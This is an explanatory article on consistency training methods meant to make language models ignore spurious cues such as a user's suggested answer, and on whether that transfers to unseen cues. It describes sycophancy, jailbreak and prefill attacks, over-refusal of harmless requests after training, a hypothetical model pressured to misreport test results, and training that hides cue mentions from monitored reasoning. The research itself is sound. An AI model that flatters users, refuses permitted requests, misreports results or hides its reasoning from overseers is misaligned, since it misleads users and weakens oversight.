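# When does training a model to ignore known spurious cues make it ignore unknown ones?

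## What is a spurious cue, and what does it mean to train a model to ignore it?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write their answers by predicting what text should follow a prompt. Anything in the prompt can shift that prediction, including things with no bearing on the right answer. A *spurious cue* is a feature of the input that influences the model's answer but should not. Take this multiple-choice question:

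> Which planet is closest to the Sun?
> A. Venus, B. Mars, C. Mercury, D. Earth.
> Answer with a single letter only.

Now put one sentence in front of it:

> I think the answer is B.
> Which planet is closest to the Sun?
> A. Venus, B. Mars, C. Mercury, D. Earth.
> Answer with a single letter only.

The bare question is the *clean prompt*, and the question with the extra sentence is the *wrapped prompt*. A model that follows the cue gives the correct answer, C, to the clean prompt but switches to the user's wrong guess, B, on the wrapped one. A cue like this one, which pushes the model towards a particular answer, is a *biasing cue*.

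A cue can influence a model without changing the letter it answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts in this format and compares the probability that the model gives each letter with and without the added sentence. Suppose a model gives C a probability of 0.80 and B a probability of 0.05 without the user's sentence, and 0.50 and 0.30 with it. The lead of C over B, in log-odds, falls from log(0.80/0.05), or about 2.8, to about 0.5. The model still answers C, but the same drop of 2.3 would have changed its answer on a question where C started with a lead of less than 2.3.

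The best-known failure of this kind is *sycophancy*. It is popularly defined as a tendency to give responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones, a definition that *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces to Sharma and colleagues. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) uses a narrower definition that is easier to test, in which sycophancy is a change of answer caused by the user stating a belief. Agreement alone does not count, so a model that answers C whether or not the user guesses C is not being sycophantic.

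Many models write out their reasoning step by step before giving a final answer, which is called *chain-of-thought* reasoning. A cue can affect this reasoning as well as the answer. The model may argue at length for B without mentioning that the user suggested it, so someone reading the argument can't tell that the suggestion influenced it.

*Consistency training* is a form of *fine-tuning*, the further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It teaches the model to behave on the wrapped prompt as it does on the clean one. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy case in which the clean prompt is "What is 2+2?" and the wrapped prompt adds that a math expert usually answers 5. The model replies "4" to the clean prompt, and training teaches it to give the same reply to the wrapped one. Nobody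 has to supply a correct answer, since the target is the model's own behaviour on the clean prompt. Versions of the method differ in whether they match the text, the model's internal activations or the rate of some outcome.

### Someone has to choose what to ignore

In mathematical terms, consistency training asks for an *invariance*: the output should not change when a given feature of the input changes. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write it as

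f(g(x)) = f(x) for all x.

Here x is the clean prompt, g is the edit that adds the cue, and f is the model's behaviour. For the planet question, g adds "I think the answer is B" before the question, and the equation requires the model to give the same answer with or without this sentence.

The equation does not specify which edits belong in g. The set cannot include every edit, because some, such as replacing "closest to" with "farthest from", change the correct answer. A model whose answer stayed the same under every possible edit would have to give the same answer to every question. Developers must therefore decide which edits should not affect the answer. In practice, they list the cues they know about and build wrapped prompts from them, and that list serves as g. A *listed cue* is one they knew about and trained against, and any other cue is an *unlisted cue*. *Consistency Training Can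 Entrench Misalignment* (2026) notes that choosing a consistency method also means choosing, often implicitly, which outputs or internal states to compare and how to measure the distance between them.

One might object that this only replaces the difficulty of writing good answers with that of writing good lists. Pres and colleagues answer a version of this objection by arguing that checking whether two responses agree is much easier than producing the right response from scratch, and that language models can help propose related inputs. This is a good answer to the concern about labour, but it helps less with cues that neither the developers nor their models propose.

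Whether a feature is spurious is a judgement about the task. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) informally describes a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something an analyst thinks should not matter. Using a film's genre to predict its star rating, for example, may be reasonable in one application and a mistake in another. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) argues that the term cannot be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the domain. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) surveys how researchers use the word and finds four standards: whether the feature is relevant to the task, whether it will still predict well on new data, whether a human would use it, and whether using it does harm. In one of the paper's examples, a network learned to predict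 pneumonia from a metal token that technicians place in the corner of a chest X-ray. The token fails all four standards, while other features fail only one.

Some cues cannbe removed to make a clean version of the prompt. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, give the example of answer order. Models can favour an option because of its place in the list, and the options have to appear in some order. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, note that information about a user's politics or expertise can be spread through a whole text, so that cutting a single sentence would not remove it.

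No list of cues can be complete. Users put their opinions in their own words, and attackers look for wrappers that developers missed. Other cues are unintended, such as a pattern in a long document or the apparent wishes of whoever set the task. Chua and colleagues note that it is hard to predict which biases a deployed model will meet. Developers would therefore like training on listed cues to also reduce sensitivity to unlisted ones, an effect called *transfer*.

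Nobody can directly measure whether a model ignores unknown cues, because a cue has to be known before anyone can test it. Experimenters therefore leave some known cues out of training and test the model on those. These *held-out cues* are an imperfect substitute for unknown ones, since the same people chose which cues to train on and which to hold out.

### Cows, camels and two meanings of invariance

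This problem was known in machine learning well before chatbots. The standard illustration, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), is an image classifier trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow pictures happen to show green pastures, and most of the camel pictures show deserts. The classifier does well on its training data but fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches, because it has learned to label green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. The thought experiment draws on a real test in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), in which a commercial recognition system identified cows in Alpine pastures but not cows by the sea.

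Nothing had gone wrong with the training as such. Ordinary training follows *empirical risk minimization* (ERM): pool all the data and pick the model f with the lowest average error,

(1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is an example, yᵢ its correct label and n the number of examples. If grass predicts "cow" nearly as well as the shape of a cow does, this average gives little reason to prefer the shape.

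Arjovsky and colleagues propose keeping data from different environments separate, instead of shuffling it together as is common practice. An *environment* is a set of data collected under one condition, such as one country, hospital or camera. Suppose 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand in green pastures, and 90% in another's. The link between green and cow is strong in both countries but varies between them, while the link between cow shape and cow stays the same. Shuffling the two sets together loses the information about which link varies.

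The matching test is *out-of-distribution testing*: measuring a model on data from conditions that were absent from its training. Beery and colleagues built such a test from wildlife cameras at twenty fixed sites in the American Southwest. They trained on images from ten sites and tested on nine others, with one more set aside for tuning. The species stayed much the same from site to site and the backgrounds changed. Arjovsky and colleagues state the goal more ambitiously. They want a model whose error is low in the worst environment,

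R_OOD(f) = max R_e(f), over all environments e,

where R_e(f) is the average error in environment e. "All" includes environments that nobody has sampled, and these play the part that unlisted cues play for a language model.

"Invariance" has meant slightly different things in these settings. In consistency training, the model's *output* stays the same when someone edits one feature of the input. *Counterfactual data augmentation*, which adds edited copies of examples to the training data, also relies on such edits. In the cow example, the *relation* between a feature and the correct label stays the same from one environment to the next. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues built on this idea, is designed to find features with such a stable relation to the label.

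A toy example from Eisenstein helps to distinguish the two. In a set of short restaurant reviews, most writers like pizza and dislike sushi. A review of pizza is positive with probability (1+α)/2, where α is between −1 and 1, so at α = 0.6 the probability is 80%. Swapping "pizza" for "sushi" in a review does not change its sentiment, since "the sushi was delicious" is as positive as "the pizza was delicious". A good classifier's output should therefore be invariant to the swap, even though "pizza" does predict a positive review in this data. In another city α might be −0.6, and only 20% of pizza reviews would be positive. So the relation between "pizza" and the label is not invariant across environments, while the relation between "delicious" and the label probably is.

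Here both approaches train the classifier to ignore the food, but they have different requirements. The edit approach requires someone to name the feature and change it, but it doesn't need correct labels if the target is the model's own answer to the clean input, as in consistency training. The environment approach needs labels and several sources of data, but nobody has to name the feature, provided that its link to the label differs among the environments. This makes it attractive to anyone worried about unlisted cues. Veitch and colleagues connect the two approaches by proving that, under certain causal assumptions, the best edit-invariant predictor on the training data remains the best edit-invariant predictor after the spurious association shifts.

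### How far a cue can be from the list

Suppose a developer has trained a model to ignore the cue "I think the answer is B". Cues that the developer didn't train on fall into three groups, based on how similar they are to that sentence.

A *rewording* is the same cue in other words, such as "I'm quite sure the answer is B". Developers can cover many rewordings in advance. Chua and colleagues, for instance, had GPT-4 write 64 slight paraphrases of their training cue. But it isn't always clear what counts as a rewording. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025), a test of sycophancy over several turns of conversation, includes gentle, personal and authoritative versions of the same claim. An appeal to experts arguably changes more than the wording, since their opinion is better evidence than a user's hunch.

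A *new cue* also pushes the model toward a particular answer, but by different means. In one used by Chua and colleagues, the prompt contains a few solved examples with a black square beside each correct option, then a final question with the square beside a wrong option. There is no stated opinion for the model to disbelieve, but a model that picks up the pattern will choose the marked answer. The right response is still the one the model would give without the squares.

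A *new pressure* is a different kind of influence, and it may call for a different response. One example is a jailbreak, a prompt that wraps a harmful request in a role-play, or hides it in a long list of harmless ones, so that the model complies with something it would otherwise refuse. A model that has learned to stick to its answer on multiple-choice questions may not have learned anything about refusing. For jailbreaks, at least, a developer can still remove the wrapper and use the model's refusal of the bare request as the training target, as Irpan and colleagues do.

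The last distance, to other pressures, is the hardest because the model can't always respond as if the cue were absent. That policy is enough for a reworded cue or a new one like the black square, but it fails when a user objects to an answer and supplies new evidence. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, count a response as sycophantic only if the user gives a cue, the response moves towards it, and the response becomes less truthful or less well grounded as a result. By this definition, it isn't sycophantic to change an answer because of good evidence, or to acknowledge that a user is upset while keeping the facts straight. A model that ignored the evidence or the distress would be invariant, but its response would be wrong. The same problem can arise with cues closer to those used in training. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses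 Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, observe that cues are sometimes right, and argue that a good remedy would leave the model able to follow a cue that names the correct answer.

The same problem came up earlier in text classification. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that the correct label depends on many of the features that researchers call spurious. Negation is a simple example. Eisenstein recalls that classifiers had learned to treat it as a sign that two sentences contradict each other. That is a poor shortcut, but adding "not" to a sentence often changes the correct label, so a classifier that ignored the word would be no better.

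Pres and colleagues have a more general equation for such cases:

f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)).

When an edit g changes the input, the output should change in a specified way g′. Invariance is the special case in which g′ does nothing, and training on clean-prompt responses assumes this case. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes a situation where invariance would be the wrong choice because a model has learned a relevant safety fact but does not mention it when the prompt only touches on the subject. The training target then comes from a prompt with the fact added, since the response to the original prompt is what needs to change.

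A developer may therefore have to anticipate both a new pressure and the proper response to it. For example, a manager might tell a model working on a software project that one more failed test will end the project. The model should report the test results as it would have without that message. Perhaps it should also mention that it was under pressure to report something else, which no response to the clean prompt would include.

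## How does consistency training work on a language model?

The versions of consistency training share a goal, but each uses a different loss to measure the gap between the clean and the wrapped prompt. The loss determines how much of the model's behaviour may still change when a cue is present.

### Training on the model's own clean response

*Bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced, works on the text of the response. Each training example takes three steps:

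1. Give the model the clean prompt and record its response, including any reasoning. On the planet question, it might explain that Mercury has the smallest orbit and answer C.
2. Pick one of the options at random, say B, and add a cue for it to the prompt: "I think the answer is B."
3. Fine-tune the model to produce the recorded response when it gets the wrapped prompt.

With x and g(x) again standing for the clean and wrapped prompts, and y for the recorded response, the loss for one example is

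−log P_θ(y | g(x)),

where P_θ is the probability that the model being trained gives to y. This is the standard fine-tuning loss, so BCT needs no access to the inside of the model. Chua and colleagues ran it on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. They used 10,000 of these examples, half with written reasoning and half with only an answer. They also mixed in 10,000 ordinary instructions, with the model's own responses, to preserve its ability to follow instructions.

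Choosing the cue at random in step 2 keeps it from carrying information about the recorded answer. Suppose the cue always named a wrong option, and the model answered 80% of the clean questions correctly. If its errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, the cue would match the recorded answer in only about 7% of examples (0.2 × 1/3). The model could then lower its loss by learning to avoid whatever answer the user suggests. It would do well on tests in which the user is always wrong, but badly with users who are right. When the cue is picked at random from all four options, it matches the recorded answer 25% of the time, and the best the model can do is ignore it.

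Later experiments have not always done this. Irpan and colleagues always had the user prefer a wrong answer. Gupta and colleagues included cues that pointed to the correct answer in 239 of their 1,213 training questions.

None of the three steps requires a correct label, so the recorded response may be wrong. If the model answers "A, Venus" to the clean prompt, BCT trains it to answer Venus on the wrapped prompt as well. The model still gets the planet wrong, but the user's guess no longer has anything to do with it. (Chua and colleagues did make one exception. Some of their prompts had the user doubt the correct answer, and writing those took labels.)

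Training without labels is most useful when people struggle to judge the reasoning. Chua and colleagues read several hundred responses to questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. They found that 27.2% of the original model's responses argued coherently for the wrong answer that the cue suggested, compared with 15.1% after BCT. A grader who didn't know the subject might have rewarded those arguments.

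The recorded response also has to come from the model being trained. When Irpan and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on responses from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini's accuracy on MMLU fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. When they used Gemini's own responses instead, its accuracy was 89.1%.

### Matching activations

BCT constrains only the model's response. *Activation consistency training* (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced, constrains the computation that produces it. A language model processes text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called the token's *activations*, which the next layer takes as input. A token's activations also depend on the tokens before it, so a cue at the start of a prompt can change the activations of every token that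 follows.

Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues checked whether consistent activations would help at all. They used *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run of a model into another:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the wrapped prompt, padding the shorter prompt so that the two line up, and overwrite the activations at every layer and position with the saved ones.
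3. Stop overwriting when the response begins, and let the model answer.

Patching raised the rate at which Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, avoided the user's wrong suggestion from 49% to 86%. Patching a single middle layer raised it only to 65%, which suggests that the cue acts through many layers.

Patching is no use as a defence, because it requires the clean version of each prompt, and a deployed model gets only the wrapped one. ACT instead trains the model to produce the clean activations by itself. Its loss is

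average over t and l of ‖h_θ,t,l(g(x)) − h_0,t,l(x)‖².

Here h_θ,t,l(g(x)) is the vector of activations at token t and layer l when the model being trained processes the wrapped prompt. The second term, h_0,t,l(x), is the corresponding vector when the original model processes the clean prompt, and it stays fixed. The loss is the squared distance between the two vectors. Computing it takes only the prompts, so ACT needs no recorded responses.

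Irpan and colleagues average the loss only over the longest ending that the two prompts share, because training on every position made the model's behaviour diverge. In the planet example the cue comes first, so the shared ending is the whole question with its options. If the user had added "I think the answer is B" at the end, the loss would cover little more than the token that marks the end of the text. Gupta and colleagues put every training cue before the question for this reason. Irpan and colleagues note that this restriction weakens ACT against jailbreaks that add text at the end, although ACT still reduced them.

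ACT and BCT had different effects on Gemma 3 4B, even though a model with the same activations should give the same response. Irpan and colleagues tracked each method's loss while training the model with the other. Training with BCT moved the activations on the two prompts further apart, and training with ACT barely reduced BCT's loss. So a model can learn to give the clean response without processing the prompt as if it were clean.

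*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) adds two methods that match other parts of the computation. Each layer of the model contains an attention step, which sets how much each token draws on each earlier one, and a small network called an MLP, which processes every token separately. *MLP consistency training* (MLPCT) compares the activations inside the MLP. Its loss is one minus their cosine similarity, so it penalises differences in direction but not in size. *Attention consistency training* (AttCT) compares how attention is distributed over the earlier tokens, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Both methods average over the tokens that the prompts share, which limits them in the same way as ACT. In a *prefill attack*, for example, the attacker writes the first words of the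 model's response, such as "Yes, absolutely". This puts the manipulation in the response, and Gautam and colleagues found that ACT, MLPCT and AttCT had almost nothing to train on. BCT, which trains on the response, stopped these attacks completely in their test.

### Scoring the model's own responses

During BCT the model only ever trains on good responses, which it wrote without the cue. It never gets feedback on what it would actually write when the cue is there. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* proposes a method, OPCT, that provides this feedback. It uses two copies of the model: a student, which changes during training, and a teacher, which stays frozen. The student sees the wrapped prompt and writes a response. The teacher sees the clean prompt and writes nothing, but calculates how likely it would have been to write each token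 of the student's response. The difference at token t is

δ_t = log P_θ(y_t | y_<t, g(x)) − log P_0(y_t | y_<t, x),

where y_t is the token, y_<t is the part of the response before it, P_θ is the student's probability and P_0 the teacher's.

Suppose the student's response to the planet question begins "The user thinks it's B". If the student gave the word "user" a probability of 0.60 and the teacher gave it 0.02, then δ is log(0.60/0.02), or about 3.4, and training makes that word less likely there. Where the two copies assign similar probabilities, δ is close to zero and training changes little. Summing δ over each response and averaging over the student's responses gives the *reverse KL divergence* from the student to the teacher. "Reverse" means that the average is over responses the student writes, whereas in BCT it is over responses the original model wrote. OPCT can penalise a mention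 of the cue as well as a wrong answer, because the teacher's prompt doesn't include the user's opinion.

The paper compares OPCT with BCT on three models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. On average, the models gave the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time before consistency training, 11.2% after BCT and 8.1% after OPCT. OPCT also did less harm to the models' other abilities. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b lost between 15 and 35 percentage points on three tests of general ability after BCT against sycophancy, and no more than about 7 after OPCT. BCT doesn't always do this much harm. In Chua and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on clean prompts fell only from 62.9% to 61.5%. OPCT takes more computing time because the student has to write new responses at every step.

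### Matching only a rate

All the methods described so far constrain much more than the final answer. *Rate matching consistency training* (RMCT), from Imran and colleagues, constrains only how often the model does a particular thing, such as choosing the option the user suggested.

The model answers each version of a question N times, and a classifier T marks each response y_i with 1 if it shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The rate for prompt x is

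p_x = (1/N) Σ T(x, y_i).

One version of the prompt, usually the clean one, supplies a target rate, p_ref. Every response to the other versions then earns the reward

r = −(p_x − p_ref)(T(x, y_i) − p_x).

Suppose the model chooses B on 40% of its attempts at the wrapped prompt and 5% of its attempts at the clean one. The first bracket is then 0.35. A response that chooses B gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21, and any other response gets −0.35 × (−0.40) = +0.14. Reinforcement learning makes the positively rewarded responses more common, and the rewards shrink to zero as the wrapped-prompt rate approaches 5%. If that rate dropped below 5%, the signs would flip and choosing B would get the positive reward. RMCT therefore doesn't teach the model to avoid the user's suggestion, even if every cue in the training data is wrong.

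The reward does not depend on how the model reaches its answer or on whether it mentions the user's guess. Imran and colleagues designed it this way because BCT also trains models to stop mentioning cues, which makes their reasoning harder to monitor.

RMCT can also work without a clean prompt. The target can be the average rate over several versions of a question that all contain cues, and training then moves the rate for each version towards that average. This would suit cues that nobody can remove, such as the order of the options, although the published experiments all used a clean prompt as the reference. RMCT needs few questions but many responses. Imran and colleagues trained on 64 questions with 128 responses to each of two versions, or 16,384 in total, while BCT needed at least 2,000 examples to have a clear effect.

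| Method | What training holds constant | What it leaves free | Does it need a clean prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | The text of the response | Internal activations | Yes |
| ACT | Activations on the shared ending of the prompts | Activations before that ending; the response, except through the activations | Yes, with a shared ending |
| MLPCT | Direction of the MLP activations on shared tokens | Their size; the response, except through the activations | Yes, with shared tokens |
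| AttCT | Attention patterns on shared tokens | Other activations; the response, except through attention | Yes, with shared tokens |
| OPCT | The probability of each token in the model's own responses | Internal activations | Yes, or another prompt that brings out the desired behaviour |
| RMCT | How often one chosen behaviour occurs | The reasoning, the wording and any mention of the cue | No, a set of related prompts is enough |

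### How well it works on listed cues

Irpan and colleagues tested BCT and ACT on five Google models. For sycophancy, they trained the models on prompts in which the user prefers a wrong answer, then tested them on MMLU questions with the same kind of suggestion added. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model avoided the user's wrong answer.

| Model | Before training | After ACT | After BCT |
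|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 64.0 | 61.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 82.4 | 80.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 73.3 | 74.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 80.1 | 79.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 |

The four Gemma models improved by 10 to 15 points with either method. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which started out much less sycophantic, gained about 3 points from BCT, and its gain from ACT is within the margin of error. Accuracy on clean questions mostly held steady or rose slightly, but it fell by about 2.5 points each for Gemma 2 2B and Gemini 2.5 Flash with ACT.

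Even an unbiased model wouldn't score 100 on this measure, because it would sometimes choose the user's wrong answer by mistake. Gemma 2 2B gets 61% of the clean questions right. If its errors are spread evenly, it would choose any given wrong option about 13% of the time, so a model that ignored the user completely would score about 87. Activation patching nearly reached that, at 86. ACT covered only about 40% of the distance from the starting point, and BCT about a third.

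Other experiments found larger effects. Chua and colleagues found that BCT removed 86% of the trained cue's influence on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The *self-training control*, which used the same amount of fine-tuning but only on clean prompts, removed 28%. Gupta and colleagues trained four of the methods on the same data. On Gemma 2 2B, BCT and RMCT removed at least three quarters of the trained cue's influence, and ACT and AttCT removed about half. On Llama 3.1 8B, RMCT removed nearly all of it and BCT removed the least. The ranking of the methods evidently depends on the model. None of them reliably removes the whole effect, even for a trained cue.

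To train models against jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues wrapped each harmful request in several ways and kept only the cases where the model refused the bare request but complied with the wrapped one. This left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model. They measured how often attacks succeeded on ClearHarm, a set of plainly harmful requests. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate fell from 67.8% to 2.9% with BCT and to 52.2% with ACT. The test mixed jailbreaks from the training data with new ones, so these figures cover both known and unknown cues.

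BCT also made the model refuse more harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of requests that sound dangerous but aren't, the share Gemini 2.5 Flash answered fell from 89.5% to 77.9%. On similar requests from WildJailbreak, it fell from 98.1% to 73.1%. The first drop is uncertain because that test had only 86 requests, but the second is well outside the margin of error. With ACT, the WildJailbreak figure fell only to 95.2%. Requests in both sets are much more likely than ordinary ones to trigger a refusal, so typical users would probably notice less of a change. In a post about the work, Irpan and colleagues still recommend BCT because it is simpler to build into a training pipeline.

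The extra refusals probably have the same cause as the problem with cues that are always wrong. Every jailbreak example in the training set had a refusal as its target. A model can fit such data by learning either to ignore the wrapper and judge the request, or to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. Only the first strategy would also fit harmless requests in the same wrappers with normal answers as targets. Irpan and colleagues expect that mixing in suitable data would fix the problem, but they left it out to compare the methods on their own.

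### The clean prompt sets the standard

All of these results depend on the model behaving well on the clean prompt. Irpan and colleagues point out that consistency training could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe, so they dropped every harmful request that the model didn't refuse in its clean form. OPCT has the same limit, since the teacher can only pass on its own behavior. RMCT can work without a clean prompt, but if the model misbehaves on every version of a question, the target average will be bad too. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* tested models that researchers had deliberately made sycophantic, and found that consistency training tended to make them more sycophantic.

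A clean prompt omits the listed cue but may still contain others. Suppose the planet question came after a few solved examples whose answers all happened to be D, and nobody had noticed. The examples would appear in both the clean and the wrapped prompt. If they swayed the model towards D, it would answer D both times, and BCT would train it to keep doing so. The loss doesn't directly train the model to ignore the pattern, so if training on users' guesses makes the model less sensitive to it, that is a side effect.

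## Does learning to ignore one biasing cue carry over to others?

In the published experiments, training a model to ignore one biasing cue usually makes it less sensitive to others, but the effect is much weaker than on the trained cue. The effect also varies widely between cues, and a few held-out cues influenced the model more after training than before.

Chua and colleagues got the earliest of these results with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model now far behind the best ones. They trained it with BCT on a single cue, the user's suggested answer, and tested it on eight others. The test questions were also new, and most came from four datasets that weren't among the three used for training, so the experiment measured transfer to new cues and new tasks at once.

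### Training on a user's guess

The cues in these tests nearly always point to a wrong answer. A model will sometimes pick that answer by mistake even without a cue, so Chua and colleagues subtract the rate at which this happens. The result is the *biased reasoning rate* (BRR):

BRR = P(cued wrong answer | wrapped prompt) − P(same answer | clean prompt).

GPT-3.5 gave the user's wrong answer to 35.5% of the wrapped prompts and 12.5% of the clean ones, so its BRR was 23 percentage points. After BCT, it gave that answer to 15.6% of the wrapped prompts, which leaves a BRR of 3.1 points. The *BRR ratio* is the BRR after training divided by the BRR before, which is just under 0.14 in this case. A ratio of 0 means the cue no longer has any effect, and a ratio of 1 means training didn't change its effect.

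This definition doesn't fit two of the held-out cues, because they don't push towards one particular option. For these, the BRR is how often the model changes its answer when the user asks "Are you sure?" or when the options swap places.

| Cue | What the model sees | BRR before (%) | After self-training control | After BCT | BRR ratio for BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (trained) | The user's guess | 23 | 16 | 3 | 0.14 |
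| Wrong solved example | The same question earlier in the prompt, with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 | 0.29 |
| "Are you sure?" | The user doubts a correct answer | 50 | 39 | 17 | 0.34 |
| Black squares | A square that marked the right option in earlier examples, now beside a wrong one | 52 | 34 | 21 | 0.41 |
| Irrelevant fact | A trivial fact about a wrong option, such as its first letter | 14 | 12 | 6 | 0.42 |
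| Hindsight | Examples in which good bets always win, then a bet whose outcome is misleading | 34 | 33 | 25 | 0.73 |
| Planted answer | A wrong answer in the model's own earlier turn | 33 | 32 | 25 | 0.74 |
| Wrong argument | Reasoning in favour of a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 | 0.89 |
| Answer order | Two options in swapped positions | 51 | 48 | 49 | 0.95 |
| Average of the eight held-out cues | | 43 | 38 | 27 | 0.63 |

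On average, the BRR for held-out cues fell 16 points, from 43% to 27%. It fell 5 points, to 38%, in the self-training control, which was trained without any cues. The other 11 points, about two thirds of the drop, came from training on wrapped prompts. Chua and colleagues describe the overall result as a 37% reduction, but relative to the control it is about 29%.

The control accounts for more of BCT's improvement on some cues than on others. BCT reduced the influence of the black squares by 31 points, but the control reduced it by 18, so more than half of that improvement did not come from learning to ignore a cue. For the planted answer, BCT reduced the influence by 8 points and the control by only 1. BCT did better than the control on every held-out cue except answer order.

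Held-out cues still had an average BRR of 27% after training, which is higher than the 23% for the suggested answer before the model was trained to ignore it.

### Variety in the training data

Chua and colleagues varied the cue during training. They used the 64 paraphrases from GPT-4 and a negated version, in which the user says that the correct answer is probably wrong, and they put the cue in different parts of the prompt. When they used only one version of the cue, the BRR ratio on held-out cues was 0.80 instead of 0.63, which works out to a BRR of about 34%, only 4 points below the control.

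The number of examples seems to matter less than their variety. In another run, Chua and colleagues used 2,000 BCT examples instead of 10,000 and mixed them with 98,000 ordinary instructions. The ratio was 0.66, almost as good as in the main experiment. They also trained the model on wrapped prompts with answers but no written reasoning, then tested it with reasoning. The ratio was 0.70, so most of the transfer doesn't depend on showing the model unbiased reasoning.

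The single-version run doesn't show which kinds of variety helped, because Chua and colleagues didn't test paraphrases, negation and position separately. Later work suggests that position is important.

### Which cues resisted

Chua and colleagues looked for a pattern in how much the training transferred to different cues and found no obvious one. Transfer was not consistently greater for cues that more closely resemble a user's guess. A wrong solved example and a planted answer both explicitly present a certain option as correct, but their ratios were 0.29 and 0.74. The ratio for the black squares, which contain no claim, fell between them at 0.41.

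Chua and colleagues offer a hypothesis for each of the two weakest results but tested neither. A wrong argument may work by getting the model to copy flawed reasoning steps, while the other cues anchor it on a particular answer. Answer order may be hard to learn to ignore because it adds no extra text to the prompt.

They did test whether BCT makes a model steadier in general. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each of 600 questions, adding slang, typos or irrelevant background while keeping the correct answer the same. Chua and colleagues then measured how widely the model's answers to the ten versions were spread, using entropy:

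H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of the ten answers that go to each option. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0 bits. One that answers A seven times, B twice and C once scores 1.16.

GPT-3.5's sensitivity to irrelevant wording averaged 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 after BCT. The control also averaged 1.10. GPT-4 scored 0.76, so there was room to improve. BCT had made the model better at resisting several kinds of push towards a wrong answer, but it had not made the model less sensitive to irrelevant wording. This test therefore doesn't support the idea that training on biasing cues teaches a model to ignore irrelevant details in general.

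### Training on an argument instead

Imran and colleagues reversed the experiment by training on an argument for a wrong answer, one of the cues that Chua and colleagues' training had barely affected. The user attributes the argument to someone else and asks the model not to be biased by it. The five held-out cues were the suggested answer, the irrelevant fact, the planted answer, the black squares and wrong solved examples. Both models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, reasoned before answering.

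BCT reduced the influence of the trained argument more than RMCT did, on both models. The results on held-out cues were different:

- On Llama, the two methods reduced the average influence of the held-out cues by about the same amount, and both reductions were statistically significant.
- On gpt-oss-20b, RMCT produced a significant reduction. With BCT the average was statistically indistinguishable from its starting point, mainly because the model became significantly more likely to follow a planted answer.

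BCT may have failed on the planted answer because that was the only cue in the set that spanned more than one turn of conversation. But Chua and colleagues had found a modest improvement on a similar cue, so BCT doesn't always fail on such cues. When Imran and colleagues trained on incorrectly solved examples as well as arguments, the two methods had comparable effects on the remaining held-out cues.

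Control models trained on two copies of the clean prompt stayed close to the original model on most held-out cues, so ordinary drift from fine-tuning is unlikely to explain the transfer.

Their measure is the *switch rate*, the share of questions on which the model gives the cued answer with the cue but not without it, rather than the BRR. Random variation alone produces some switches. If a model ignores the cue completely and picks the cued option 20% of the time, then in two independent attempts, one with the cue and one without, it will pick that option only with the cue in 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of cases. Its BRR would be zero, because switches in the other direction cancel these out. This variation probably matters here, since the test questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set on which Llama's accuracy without a cue was 13% before training.

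Gupta and colleagues calculated exact switch rates for RMCT on Llama from the logs that Imran and colleagues released. At the middle of the three learning rates, which set how far each training step changes the model, the switch rate on the trained cue fell from 65% to about 14%. The average on the held-out cues was 32% after training, down from the 42% that Gupta and colleagues measured for the original model. That is a drop of about a quarter, compared with nearly four fifths for the trained cue. At the lowest learning rate, RMCT halved the switch rate on the trained cue but left the held-out average at 41 to 44%, so a model can evidently become much better at ignoring one cue without becoming better at ignoring others.

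Gupta and colleagues repeated the training at the middle rate. The effect was in the same direction but smaller on the trained cue, whose switch rate fell only to about 36%. Two training runs gave held-out averages of 37.5% and 30.9%. Because runs vary this much, a small difference between methods is weak evidence that one is better.

### Four methods on the same data

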